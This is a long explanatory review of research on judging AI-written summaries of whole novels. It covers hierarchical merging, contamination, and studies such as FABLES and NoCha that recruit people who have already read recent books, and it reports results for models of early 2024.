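# Judging Machine-Written Book Summaries with People Who Have Read the Book

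## Why a book summary is hard to check

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can summarize a whole novel in a page. Checking whether the summary is accurate is much harder, because the judge has to know the book. Since 2023 a small number of researchers, most of them at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, have worked on this problem, mainly by hiring people who had already read a book for pleasure to judge summaries of it.

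*Yellowface*, a thriller by R. F. Kuang, follows a writer named June who passes off a manuscript by her dead friend Athena Liu as her own. According to one machine-written summary, Athena's mother Patricia discovers that June has sold the manuscript and confronts her. This sounds right to anyone who has not read the novel, because the names are correct and the scene fits a story about a stolen book. In *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a person who had read the novel rejected the claim with the comment "Patricia never confronts June."

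In this line of research, a *claim* is one statement that researchers take from a summary and rewrite so that a person can understand and check it on its own. If a summary contains "her mother finds out," researchers have to add whose mother she is and what she finds out. A claim is *faithful* if it represents the book accurately and *unfaithful* if it misrepresents the book, regardless of facts outside the book. For example, if Napoleon wins at Waterloo in a novel, the claim that he lost is unfaithful.

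Book summaries are hard to check because books are long. The 26 books that Kim and colleagues used average 121,467 tokens. A token is the unit in which language models process text, usually a word or a piece of one. The summaries average 594 tokens, so each token of summary covers about two hundred tokens of book. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) counted an average of 127,324 tokens and 98,587 words per book in a similar collection of mostly recent fiction, and estimated that reading an average book takes eight to ten hours or more.

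Rejecting a claim can also take more knowledge than confirming one. If Patricia did confront June in *Yellowface*, a judge could confirm the claim from a single scene. She does not, so to reject it the judge has to be sure that no such scene exists anywhere in the book's roughly 114,000 tokens.

### How a model summarizes a book in pieces

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The limit for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of a novel. At OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) worked around this limit in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* by training GPT-3 to summarize small sections of a book and then summarize the summaries. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) turned this procedure into a set of prompts that need no further training, and called it *hierarchical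 merging*.

1. Cut the book into consecutive chunks that end at a sentence boundary and fit inside the context window.
2. Ask the model for a summary of each chunk. These are the level-0 summaries.
3. Ask the model to merge neighbouring level-0 summaries, which gives a smaller number of level-1 summaries. Where a merged summary of the preceding part of the book already exists, put it in the prompt too, so that the new one carries on from it.
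4. Repeat the merging, level by level, until one summary is left.

At each merge, the instructions, summaries and earlier context must together stay below W − G, where W is the size of the context window and G is the maximum length of the summary written at that level.

If a short novel of eight chunks is summarized by merging in pairs, as Kim and colleagues did, level 0 has eight summaries, one for each chunk. Level 1 has four, covering chunks 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. Level 2 has two, one for each half of the book, and level 3 has the finished summary. An event in chunk 3 therefore goes through four rounds of writing, and only the first prompt contains the novel's text. The average book is much longer. At 2,048 tokens a chunk, the size given to three of the five models in that study, it yields about sixty chunks and six rounds of merging.

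When a model summarizes a book in chunks, errors can enter at the lowest level because the model sees each chunk without the surrounding text. Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized the request as a marriage proposal.

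Suppose that this happened in chunk 3 of the eight. The level-1 prompt for chunks 3–4 then contains one summary with a proposal and another in which the two people show no sign of being engaged. The model may keep the proposal, drop it, or reconcile the summaries by inventing a refusal that isn't in Austen's novel. No later step checks the novel. Wu and colleagues observed that lower-level mistakes compound at each merge, and people rated their full-book summaries markedly lower than the summaries from any single step. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, report that repeated merging can also amplify fabrications in newer models. They bring source passages back in when merging, either to replace the intermediate summaries or as evidence for correcting them. With the Llama 3.1 models, this did better than plain merging on both legal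 and narrative texts.

Other faults come from what a chunk summary leaves out. When the model summarizes chapter two of a mystery, it may drop a detail whose importance becomes clear only at the end. Wu and colleagues also worry about missing a slow build-up of love or resentment, because each sign may be too slight to include in a chapter summary even though the build-up is a main theme of the book.

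Text outside the story can also affect a summary. Kim and colleagues left the dedications, author biographies and acknowledgements in their files, and the last chunk of a book sometimes contained only a scrap of this material. Some models used it in their summaries. One reader complained that a summary dwelt on the digital age when the novel was not set in a modern world. This probably came from a mention of the author's social media accounts on the closing pages.

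Longer context windows remove many of the merges. In the same study, GPT-4 Turbo worked with chunks of 100,000 tokens and Claude 3 Opus with chunks of 180,000, so the prompt often held the entire novel. Later models have windows of a million tokens or more. But the person checking the summary still has to compare a page of claims with a whole book.

### Who could judge the result

The obvious way to check a book summary is to pay people to read the book. Wu and colleagues did this for their final test, using the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and then rated the machine's summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. They agreed on which of the machine's summaries were better nearly 80% of the time. But Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting training data this way would cost over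 fifty times as much per data point as their piecemeal method. Kim and colleagues ruled it out for their own work because it would take too much money and time.

To avoid having people read whole books during training, Wu and colleagues had them compare each summary only with the text that went into it, which at the higher levels meant other summaries. People can do this quickly without knowing the book, but they can catch only the errors introduced at that step. Someone who checks a level-2 summary against its level-1 inputs will miss the error about the marriage proposal because it is already in those inputs.

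Using famous books spares evaluators the reading, since plenty of people already know *Huckleberry Finn*. The drawback is *contamination*, meaning that the book, or writing about it, is in the model's training data and the model can answer from memory. The standard collection for this task, BookSum, pairs well-known public-domain books with summaries from study-guide websites. When Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the opening words of several of those summaries, it completed them. A good summary of such a book may therefore be recalled from a study guide, so its accuracy doesn't indicate how well the model would summarize a novel published last month.

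Contamination is also hard to rule out after the fact. Testers commonly change the characters' names, but when Karpinska and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from novels altered this way, it recognized the originals and identified the changed names. Testers also use closed-book tests, in which the model answers questions without the text, and conclude that a model that fails has not memorized the book. Karpinska and colleagues object that such a model may still benefit from partial memory of the plot once it has the text. They regard newly published books as the safest material, but even these become less reliable as newer models train on them.

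That leaves two options. One is to judge the summary without the book, which is fast but lets the judge catch only faults visible in the summary itself. The other is to find people who have already read a new book, as Kim and colleagues did. Karpinska and colleagues used the same kind of reader to write test claims. The weaknesses of this approach are practical. Researchers have to trust that people read the book, which books get tested depends on the readers' tastes, and it is hard to find a second reader of the same recent novel.

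### Judging the summary without the book

Chang and colleagues left the book out of the evaluation in the first systematic study of how language models summarize whole books. They bought 100 books published within the previous year, in genres from fantasy to memoir, some told chronologically and others with shifting times or narrators. The books averaged 190,000 tokens, compared with 112,000 for BookSum. They searched online for summaries of these books and found only reviews, which avoid giving away the plot. They acknowledge that a few of the books might still have been in the training data of the newest models.

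GPT-4 summarized every book twice, once by hierarchical merging and once by *incremental updating*, in which the model revises a single running summary after each chunk in order and compresses it whenever it grows too long. The running summary was meant to keep earlier events that a chunk-by-chunk method loses.

Four freelancers with long experience of proofreading English, hired through Upwork, then read the summaries, each taking a different 25 books. They had no access to the books, and the study did not require them to have read any. They were asked to highlight every passage that confused them and write down their question about it, which took about half an hour per summary. They marked 1,193 passages, 840 in the incremental summaries and 353 in the merged ones.

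The marks were sorted into eight types only after they had been collected, so that an older scheme made for weaker models would not influence the sorting. The figures below are marks per 100 sentences of summary.

| Error type | What is wrong | Merged | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, object or place appears without necessary context | 3.71 | 7.30 |
| Event omission | An event appears but key details are missing | 2.27 | 4.25 |
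| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing or thin | 1.21 | 2.75 |
| Discontinuity | The story jumps in time or point of view | 1.56 | 2.23 |
| Salience | A detail contributes nothing to the main plot | 1.03 | 1.42 |
| Language | Grammar, spelling or ambiguous wording | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Inconsistency | Two parts of the summary contradict each other | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Duplication | The same information comes twice | 1.18 | 2.12 |

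The three kinds of omission make up more than half of the total under both methods. A typical example is a sentence in which a "mysterious man" introduces the hero to a doctrine, marked with the question of who he is. Incremental updating, which is meant to preserve continuity, did worse on every type except inconsistency, where the two methods were about level. The paper's explanation is that updating is harder for the model, which has to decide at every step what to add, what to discard and whether to restructure.

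To test how reliable the marks were, Chang and colleagues had the same four people review one another's work on books they had not annotated. The reviewer asked whether the passage was really confusing, whether the summary answered the question elsewhere, and whether the gap would matter to a reader trying to follow the story. Reviewers upheld 79.7% of the human marks, but the rate of full agreement was lower because that figure includes cases where the reviewer found the passage confusing but the question badly aimed. Reviewers could reject an unwarranted mark, but nobody checked how many confusing passages the annotators had missed, since no two of them marked the same summary.

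The marks served as the model for an automatic score, also called BooookScore. GPT-4 is given the eight definitions and two fully annotated summaries, then goes through a new summary sentence by sentence and flags any sentence that contains an error. The score is the percentage of sentences without a flag, so a summary of 40 sentences with four flagged scores 90. Reviewers who did not know which marks came from a machine judged 78.2% of GPT-4's marks correct. GPT-4's average scores were also close to the human ones, at 90.8 against 89.4 for merged summaries and 82.4 against 82.1 for incremental ones. The two differed more on the types of error, with GPT-4 flagging omissions more readily than people did and being less sensitive to repetition and poor wording.

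Of the five 2023 models compared on this score, Claude 2 and GPT-4 produced the most coherent merged summaries, at 91.1 and 89.1, and a small Llama 2 model came last at 72.4. Stronger models have long since replaced all five. A more lasting result is that annotators did not always prefer the more coherent summary. When the four annotators compared pairs of GPT-4 summaries, they found the incremental one more detailed in 83 cases out of 100, and overall they preferred the merged one by only 54 to 44. Some of them were willing to accept a little confusion for a fuller account.

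Chang and colleagues did not measure faithfulness. They said that the length of the books posed serious problems for every existing way of evaluating it, and they left the question to later work. Their annotators could not have judged it from the summaries alone anyway. In one summary, a character marries his brother to a woman who, according to the same summary, is his mother. An annotator can see that something is wrong, but not whether the mistake is in the marriage or the family tree. An annotator may also mark an omission where the summary is faithful, since the mysterious man may be just as mysterious in the novel. Annotators would probably not mark the scene between Patricia and June, because both women have names and the quarrel has a cause.

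A manual check of some summaries of Janika Oza's *A History of Burning* found factual errors from every system tested. GPT-4 gave the parentage of a character named Hari correctly in one place and wrongly in another, which an attentive annotator might have caught from the summary alone. Claude 2 named the wrong woman as his mother, an error that an annotator could detect only by knowing the novel.

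## Choosing the books and finding people who have read them

Kim and colleagues found readers before choosing the books, the reverse of the usual order. They looked on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, for people who said they had already read at least one English book from 2023 or 2024. Then they bought electronic copies of books those people listed. Because the readers had finished the books for their own enjoyment, the project paid only for their time as judges. It ended up with 14 readers, all native speakers of English, and 26 books.

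Karpinska and colleagues used the same method to build NoCha, a collection of true and false claims about novels for testing models. They hired 18 people on Upwork and added five volunteers, three of whom had co-written the paper. All 23 had university degrees. One was a former college English professor and another had a doctorate in English literature. Some read so much new fiction that publishers sent them advance copies, which let them write claims about novels not yet on sale. The collection covers 63 recent books and four classics: *Anne of Green Gables*, *Little Women*, *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* and *The Great Gatsby*.

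### How the readers' tastes shape the sample

With this method, researchers can only test books their readers happened to read. These totals come from the book lists in the two papers.

| | Kim and colleagues | Karpinska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 14 | 23 |
| Books | 26 | 67 |
| Published in 2024 | 2 | 30 |
| Published in 2023 | 22 | 33 |
| Older | 2 | 4 (the classics) |
| Recent books by men | 2 | 9 |
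| Nonfiction | 1 | 1 |
| Shortest and longest, in tokens | 49,762 and 243,965 | 49,156 and 336,288 |

Women wrote 24 of the 26 books in the first sample. Twelve of the books are at least partly romances, and 23 are labeled romance, fantasy, thriller or mystery. The longest is Rebecca Yarros's *Fourth Wing*, a fantasy, and the shortest is a romance by Tessa Bailey. The second sample is broader and includes some literary fiction, such as Colm Tóibín's *Long Island*, but it also leans toward genre fiction.

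The abstract of *FABLES* describes the sample as fictional books published in 2023 or 2024, but three titles do not fit. *Flawless*, a romance by Elsie Silver, came out in June 2022. Meg Mason's *Sorrow and Bliss* came out in September 2020, so its plot had more than three years to spread online before the models summarized it in February 2024. It is also one of the seven books on which Kim and colleagues later tested whether a model could do the reader's job. The third is *The Wager*, David Grann's history of an eighteenth-century shipwreck. Although the book is recent, a model can know about the shipwreck from older sources. Karpinska and colleagues limited their collection to fiction partly to keep models from relying on outside knowledge, although it still includes a book of essays, Samantha Irby's *Quietly Hostile*.

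Twenty of the 26 books that Kim and colleagues used appear again in NoCha, so any finding the two studies share comes partly from the same novels.

The results apply most directly to recent popular fiction in English. Karpinska and colleagues say they do not know how models would do in other languages or domains, and their own results vary by genre within fiction. They credited a model with a pair of claims only if it labelled both the true and the false one correctly. On average, the six commercial models they tested did this for 56.4% of pairs about historical novels, 46.8% for contemporary novels and 38.8% for speculative fiction, which includes fantasy. If the readers had chosen more historical novels, the same models would probably have scored higher.

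The sample may also be biased toward books that people finish, since those are the ones they tend to list. A novel that many readers abandon halfway is unlikely to be included. If readers abandon such books for being hard to follow, the sample leaves out some of the books that are hardest to summarize.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the percentages themselves. Kim and colleagues had one reader judge all five models' summaries of a book, so an unusually simple plot or a strict reader affects every model's score. The ranking could still be different for other kinds of books if some models are better than others at summarizing romance.

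### Did they read it, and do they remember it?

Kim and colleagues took readers at their word that they had read the books. They told readers to make sure they had "closely read the entire book" before starting, but the paper's account of recruitment and annotation doesn't mention any test of this, such as a few questions about the plot before hiring. Because the job paid a flat fee per book, a dishonest applicant had a reason to claim to have read a book they had only skimmed.

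A person who had not read the book could still check some claims, because the annotation page showed the full text next to them, with a keyword search. One claim about Rebecca Ross's *Divine Rivals* is that Iris Winnow and Roman Kitt get married just before an attack on the town of Avalon Bluff. Anyone could search for the town and find the wedding. The false claim about *Yellowface*, that Patricia confronts June, is much harder to check this way, because a person may find nothing only because they searched for the wrong word. Someone who pretended to have read the book would therefore be least reliable on false claims, which are the most important ones to catch in this study.

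Other parts of the work give some indirect reassurance. Readers had to justify their labels in writing and quote passages from the book where they could. For two of the books, Kim and colleagues also found a second reader, who mostly agreed with the first.

In NoCha, the work itself was a better test of whether people had read the book. Karpinska and colleagues trained their readers by giving them a false claim written by a model and asking them to write the true version, which is hard to do without knowing what happens in the book. Readers also had to explain why each false claim was false, and two of the authors reviewed every claim and asked about anything unclear. But the authors had read only some of the books, so for the rest they could judge whether an explanation made sense but not whether it was right. A more direct check would be to mix in a few plausible claims that the researchers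 already know to be true or false. Neither paper describes doing this with its hired readers.

Even readers who are honest about having read a book forget parts of it, and neither paper reports how long before the job its readers had finished their books. Based on publication dates, the gap could have been a year for much of the first sample, and longer for *Sorrow and Bliss*. Kim and colleagues expected readers to be able to judge most claims without rereading the book, and provided the text for the rest.

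Karpinska and colleagues found two mistakes when they had new readers check some of the claims. In one, a new reader had to choose between claims that the main characters had been engaged for two years or for three, and chose three. The couple had been together for three years but engaged for two, which the novel mentions only once. In the other, the writer of a pair of claims about *The Great Gatsby* had mixed up parts of the book with parts of a film. Karpinska and colleagues then rechecked all their claims about the classics. They point out that none of the recent novels had been filmed, so this confusion could not affect claims about them.

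Both slips are about details. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that people judging from memory can do only "surface-level verification" and that fine-grained checking is infeasible for them. The paper gives no measurement to support this, and it overlooks that readers in *FABLES* had the text in front of them. But readers have to doubt their memory before they look something up, and the person who remembered a three-year engagement had no reason to doubt it.

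Readers can also judge a summary using knowledge from outside the book. One summary called Hannah Grace's *Wildfire* the first book in the *Icebreaker* series. A reader rejected this, correctly noting that it is the second, but added that the book itself does not state this. The reader's judgment relied on general knowledge of the series. Karpinska and colleagues anticipated this problem and told their readers to write only claims that someone could settle from the book alone.

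### How a sample of new books goes out of date

New books protect against contamination only until newer models train on them. In 2024, Karpinska and colleagues already thought that their books from 2023 might have been in the training data. They thought that those from 2024 probably were not, and that novels from May and June 2024 almost certainly came out too late to be included.

They looked for signs of this in the scores and found no consistent pattern. GPT-4o correctly labelled 56.7% of the pairs about 2023 books and 53.5% of the pairs about 2024 books, and Gemini Flash 1.5 fell from 37.4% to 30.7%. The other four commercial models seemed to do better on the newer books. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that some sets of claims may have been harder for a given model.

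The following year, Deng and colleagues chose 16 newer novels, most of them published after January 2025, to be sure that the models they tested had not seen them. It is prudent to assume that novels from 2023 or 2024 are not new to models released in 2026. Even if a novel's text is not in the training data, reviews and plot summaries may well be.

The readers' labels remain an accurate record of what the 2024 models got wrong about *Yellowface*, but they become less useful for testing later models. If a new model correctly rejects the claim that Patricia confronts June, it may have worked this out from the novel or picked it up from a discussion of the plot. It may even have seen the answer, since Kim and colleagues published all of their summaries and annotations.

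The obvious remedy is to keep adding books. Karpinska and colleagues promised to do this and had collected about ten more by the time they wrote their paper. *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, a copy of the project's web page, lists 164 claim pairs from 13 more books, added in November 2024. Each addition requires finding people who have already read a recent book, so recruiting never really ends.

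### Why asking without the book does not settle it

It would be much cheaper to keep the old books and use a closed-book test to check whether a model remembers them. If the model answers well without the text, it has almost certainly seen the book or writing about it, but a poor result does not prove that it hasn't seen either.

Suppose that a model was trained on a dozen reviews of a novel. It does badly on the closed-book test because it cannot answer detailed questions, such as whether the couple were engaged for two years or three. But its training covered who the characters are and roughly how the story ends. When it is given the text, it can use that information to find the right passage or reject a claim that does not fit the plot. Its score with the text then depends partly on memory that the closed-book test did not detect. Karpinska and colleagues also note how little anyone knows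 about memorization in these models.

Kim and colleagues ran something close to a closed-book test on seven of their books, asking GPT-4 Turbo to label 723 claims without any evidence from the text. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.305 for faithful claims and 0.167 for unfaithful ones. About nine in ten of the claims were faithful, so a score of 0.305 means that the model failed to recognize most of the true ones. This is some evidence that the model had not memorized the novels, since it should have done better if it had. But a model asked to verify a claim may reject it simply because no evidence was given, in which case the low score would reflect the prompt as much as the model's memory.

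On *The Great Gatsby*, which was almost certainly in the training data, GPT-4o got 11 of 15 claim pairs right and GPT-4 Turbo got 10. Across the whole collection, they got 55.8% and 40.2% of pairs right. One would expect both models to do better on *Gatsby* if familiarity with a book helps, but Karpinska and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from 15 pairs about one short book.

### Summaries from memory and summaries from the text

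For famous books, researchers can compare a model's summary from memory with its summary from the full text. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* with 25 classics, from the *Iliad* to *Mrs. Dalloway*. They used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can take in about a million tokens at once, enough even for *The Count of Monte Cristo*.

Each model wrote five summaries of a book from memory, given only the title and author, and five from the text, with the title and author left out and an instruction not to use any prior knowledge of the book. Both models then compared every memory summary with every text summary, for 25 comparisons per book. A win for the memory summary counted as 1, a tie as 0 and a win for the text summary as −1, so a book's score could range from −25 to 25. The results changed little when Fu and colleagues repeated the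 experiment with a setting that makes the output more varied.

The summaries written from the text won on average for every combination of writer and judge, and many books scored below −20. But when Gemini wrote the summaries, *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* scored between 19 and 25, meaning the ones written from memory won almost every time. When GPT-4.1 wrote them, the same two books scored between −3 and −25. The summaries written from memory also won in most settings for *Ulysses*, and *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 in some combinations.

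When Fu and colleagues read some of the summaries themselves, they found that Gemini's text-based summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were sometimes incomplete. Gemini tended to go through a book chapter by chapter, and the poem has many chapters, so the memory summary may have won because the text-based one stopped early.

The bigger limitation is that Fu and colleagues asked the judges which summary was more complete, so an invented episode could count in a summary's favour. The results therefore reflect how much a summary contains, and someone who knew the book would still have to check whether it was true. The judges were also the two models that had written the summaries, and GPT-4.1 favoured the memory versions more than Gemini did. It is impossible to tell how far the models obeyed the instruction to ignore what they knew, since they could recognise *Hamlet* without its title.

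A summary written from memory may also describe an adaptation instead of the book. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked models to summarize well-known books from memory and told them not to draw on adaptations. He thought DeepSeek-R1's summary of Philip K. Dick's *The Man in the High Castle* came from the television series anyway. According to the model that judged it, the summary also included an amateur scientist who invents a time machine, so some of it may have been made up.

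Fu and colleagues chose books familiar to every model, so their experiment cannot show how much partial memory of a 2023 novel would help a model summarize it. It does show that a detailed summary of a famous book is poor evidence that a model can summarize an unfamiliar one.

### What researchers can share

Copyright makes this work hard for others to repeat. Kim and colleagues could release the summaries and annotations but not the text of their 26 books. Another laboratory that wants to test a model on the same claims has to buy the books and convert them to plain text. The resulting text may differ from the original, for example if the laboratory strips out the acknowledgements that confused some models in the original study.

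Karpinska and colleagues also withheld their claims about recent books, because of copyright and to stop companies from training on them. They released claims about the classics as a public sample, so the freely available data covers the books that models have already learned the most about.

Copyright probably also affected the test itself. Google's two Gemini models returned a prohibited-content error for some of the books, which Karpinska and colleagues attribute to copyright. This removed about 48% of the cases for those models. Some books were too long for other models, and only 354 of the 1,001 pairs had an answer from all six commercial models. Anyone who wants a newer model's score on the full collection depends on Karpinska and colleagues to run the test.

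## Turning summaries into claims and having readers label them

In February 2024, Kim and colleagues had five models summarize each of the 26 books by hierarchical merging. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. GPT-4 then turned each of the 130 summaries into a list of claims, and the readers judged these lists rather than the summaries themselves.

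### How GPT-4 extracted the claims

The extraction prompt told GPT-4 that a person would check each claim against the book. Each claim had to make sense on its own, with names instead of pronouns, and be at most two sentences long. It also had to include the relevant time, place and cause whenever possible. GPT-4 produced 3,158 claims, about 24 per summary, with an average length of 20 tokens.

The instruction about time matters because facts change during a novel. In *Divine Rivals*, Roman Kitt is engaged to Elinor Little until he breaks it off and follows Iris Winnow to the war. One claim from GPT-4's summary is that Roman "is engaged to" Elinor, which is true early in the book and false later. The matching claim from Claude's summary uses "was engaged", and a separate claim covers the break-up, so a reader can judge both without guessing which chapter they refer to.

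Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, test for missing context by having a model rewrite a claim with as much context as possible, gathering evidence for both versions separately, and comparing the verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the original claim left out context it needed. An extractor can also add information that the source text does not contain, which *TriQua* (2026) reports that an extraction method called VeriScore sometimes does. A study of book summaries would then attribute the extractor's mistake to the summarizing model.

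Kim and colleagues did not test for missing context, but they checked the extraction by hand. They traced 100 randomly chosen claims back to the summaries and found all 100 there, with nothing added or changed. They also checked 20 summaries, with 371 sentences and 450 claims, for sentences that had not produced a claim. GPT-4 had skipped 3.8% of the sentences, or about 14. Twelve were generic, such as one promising intrigue and danger, and two contained minor details. GPT-4 also left out a few clauses. For example, it kept the trial of a woman accused of witchcraft but not the remark that her village misunderstood her.

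They add that no reader complained about any of these gaps. This is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because the readers saw only the claims, not the summary. They could notice that an important event was missing from the list, but they could not object to a false statement in the summary that GPT-4 had left off it.

### What a lost or badly split claim does to the score

A model's score is the share of its claims that readers labelled faithful. Suppose a summary yields 24 claims and readers accept 21 of them, for a score of 87.5%. If the extractor had missed one of the three rejected claims, the same summary would have scored 91.3%. If it had kept all three but split one into three smaller false claims, the same summary would have scored 80.8%.

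Some of these differences average out over 26 books, but not if the extractor handles one model's writing style worse than another's.

One sentence in Mixtral's summary of *Divine Rivals* was split badly. It describes the town of Avalon Bluff preparing for battle against an unknown enemy, then gives the enemy's name and title after a hyphen. The first half became claim 16, and claim 17 is just "Dacre, the god of the Underlings." The prompt had asked GPT-4 to separate claims with a hyphen, so the software that read the list probably treated the hyphen in the sentence as a separator. The fragment still counts as one of the summary's 23 claims, although it asserts almost nothing. It would also pass the check on the 100 sampled claims, since its words come from the summary.

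### How the readers labelled the claims

Each reader received the five lists for a book in random order. The order matters because someone who has spent an hour or two on one list knows the book better when starting the next. The file names contained only a number and the book's title, so readers probably could not tell which model wrote which summary.

The claims appeared beside the searchable book, and clicking on one opened a window with four labels. Readers could mark the claim *faithful*, *unfaithful*, *partial support* if the book supported only part of it, or *can't verify* if they could not tell whether it was true.

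The same window had space for a reason and for quotations. Readers wrote reasons for 1,513 claims, including many they labeled faithful, since only 736 claims received any other label. After finishing a list of claims, readers commented on it as a whole, covering major omissions, emphasis on trivial points, factual errors and the order of events.

One sentence in Mixtral's summary of *Divine Rivals* states that Iris longs to write about significant issues, while Roman, who shares a complicated background with her, excels at storytelling and "is being pressured by his father to join the family business." Only the last part became a new claim: "Roman Kitt is under pressure from his father to join the family business." The previous claim on the list, which comes from an earlier sentence, already covers Roman's storytelling. No claim covers Iris's ambition or the complicated background, so the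 reader could not reject either.

The reader labelled the claim about the father unfaithful, explaining that Roman "is not under pressure" and that his father bribes people to get him his dream job. The explanation is more useful than a low rating for the whole summary because it identifies the mistake and gives the correct version.

### Results for the models of early 2024

The percentages below are shares of each model's claims.

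| Model | Tokens per chunk | Claims per summary | Faithful | Unfaithful | Partial support | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 22.9 | 90.9 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 26.2 | 78.2 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 21.7 | 77.6 | 7.6 | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 23.2 | 71.5 | 11.3 | 13.1 | 4.1 |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 27.5 | 68.7 | 11.5 | 17.2 | 2.7 |

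Developers have since replaced all five models, so the table describes the models of early 2024. Later figures are hard to compare with it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that about 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries were unfaithful, but those summaries were of short passages, not novels. Ou and Lapata had people judge summaries of only one book.

The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the model. Mixtral could take in 32,000 tokens at once and GPT-4 8,000, but Kim and colleagues limited both to chunks of 2,048 to match the earlier study by Chang and colleagues. Mixtral therefore had to merge many more times than Claude, and each score reflects both the model and the chunk size. GPT-4 with small chunks and GPT-4 Turbo with large ones had almost the same share of faithful claims, which suggests that large chunks don't guarantee accuracy. Running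 one model at several chunk sizes would isolate the effect of chunk size.

Claude's figure also leaves out two books, Emma Cline's *The Guest* and Tessa Bailey's *Same Time Next Year*, for which Claude declined to merge the last two summaries. For *The Guest*, one of those summaries described only a table of contents or similar material, and Claude apologized and said the two did not seem to belong to the same story. GPT-4 then extracted claims from the apology, and the reader found most of them incomprehensible and unrelated to the book.

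Kim and colleagues consider declining better than inventing a plot, and they excluded both books from Claude's percentages. With them included, Claude's score is 528 of 594 claims, or 88.9%. The two sets of figures imply that the failed merges account for 23 claims, and that readers labelled 11 of those unfaithful, nearly half of all the unfaithful labels Claude received. Claude ranks first either way, but a new study should report how often a model fails to produce a summary separately from how accurate its summaries are.

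Very few summaries had only faithful labels. Kim and colleagues report five in one place and four in another, and do not explain the difference. Of the four, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote two, and GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral wrote one each. Claude wrote none, despite having by far the highest share of faithful claims. If errors were scattered at random, Claude would have had two or three such summaries and GPT-3.5 Turbo almost certainly none.

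With so few summaries, this may be due to chance or one lenient reader. Vague summaries may also give readers less to reject. Readers criticized 38.5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries as vague or generic, and none of Claude's.

### Claims, sentences or whole summaries

The simplest option is to ask readers for one rating per summary, but people tend to disagree about these ratings. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with judging each clause as right or wrong, using the same summaries of science fiction stories. When three people rated a whole summary on a 100-point scale, their scores had an average standard deviation of 18.5. When three people judged each clause and the scores were the averages of those judgments, it was 6.8. Part of the improvement is probably arithmetic, since an average of many yes-or-no answers varies less than a single rating. But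 both methods ranked the systems in the same order, and the clause judgments also showed where each error was.

A single label for a whole summary can also hide errors. Researchers usually assume that annotators call a summary faithful only if every sentence in it is. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this assumption on four existing collections of labelled summaries, all much shorter than book summaries. They had five language models judge every sentence and compared the results with the human labels. In two collections, the human labels followed the average of the sentence judgments more closely than the every-sentence rule, whichever model judged the sentences. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

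They then looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. A person checked 78 of these sentences against the source and confirmed that 61 were errors. Annotators apparently let a mistake pass if most of the summary is right.

Labelling sentences is a middle way. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) used it for summaries of short stories because earlier work had found little benefit in smaller claims. For *LongNovel* (2026), a collection for testing how well software detects errors in novel summaries, annotators marked the unfaithful sentences and explained each one. Labelling sentences requires no extraction step, so nothing gets lost or badly split. But each sentence can receive only one label, even if it contains four statements, like the one about Roman and his father. Zhang and colleagues found unsupported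 statements inside some sentences that people had labelled faithful.

Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting sentences into ever smaller claims has no natural end. The claim that California and New York banned plastic bags can be split into one claim for each state, but an extractor could go on to "California exists." Trivial claims like this are always true, so adding them inflates the score. The claims that Kim and colleagues used are not especially small. In the 20 summaries they checked, GPT-4 produced only about 1.2 claims per sentence.

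A new study could extract claims and record which sentence each one came from. It could then report both the share of faithful claims and the share of sentences with no error, and sentences that produced no claims would be easy to spot. Showing readers the summary next to the claims would also help.

The study also needs a rule for claims that are not about the plot. Kim and colleagues had their readers label claims about themes, such as one from a Mixtral summary that *Divine Rivals* "explores themes of identity, courage, and the power of words during war," which few readers would reject. The last claim from that summary is that the author thanks her agents, editors and cover designer, which is probably accurate but has nothing to do with the story. If readers label such claims faithful, a model can improve its score by summarizing the acknowledgements. *STORYSUMM* instructed its annotators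 to ignore commentary on themes, which avoids this problem but means that wrong interpretations may not be counted as errors.

### Whether to keep "partial support"

Readers labeled 417 claims as partially supported and only 248 as unfaithful, so how a study treats partial support has a large effect on its results. Kim and colleagues did not count partially supported claims as faithful. If they had, GPT-4 would score 94.1% and GPT-4 Turbo 89.7%, instead of being almost level as they are in the table, and Mixtral would move ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

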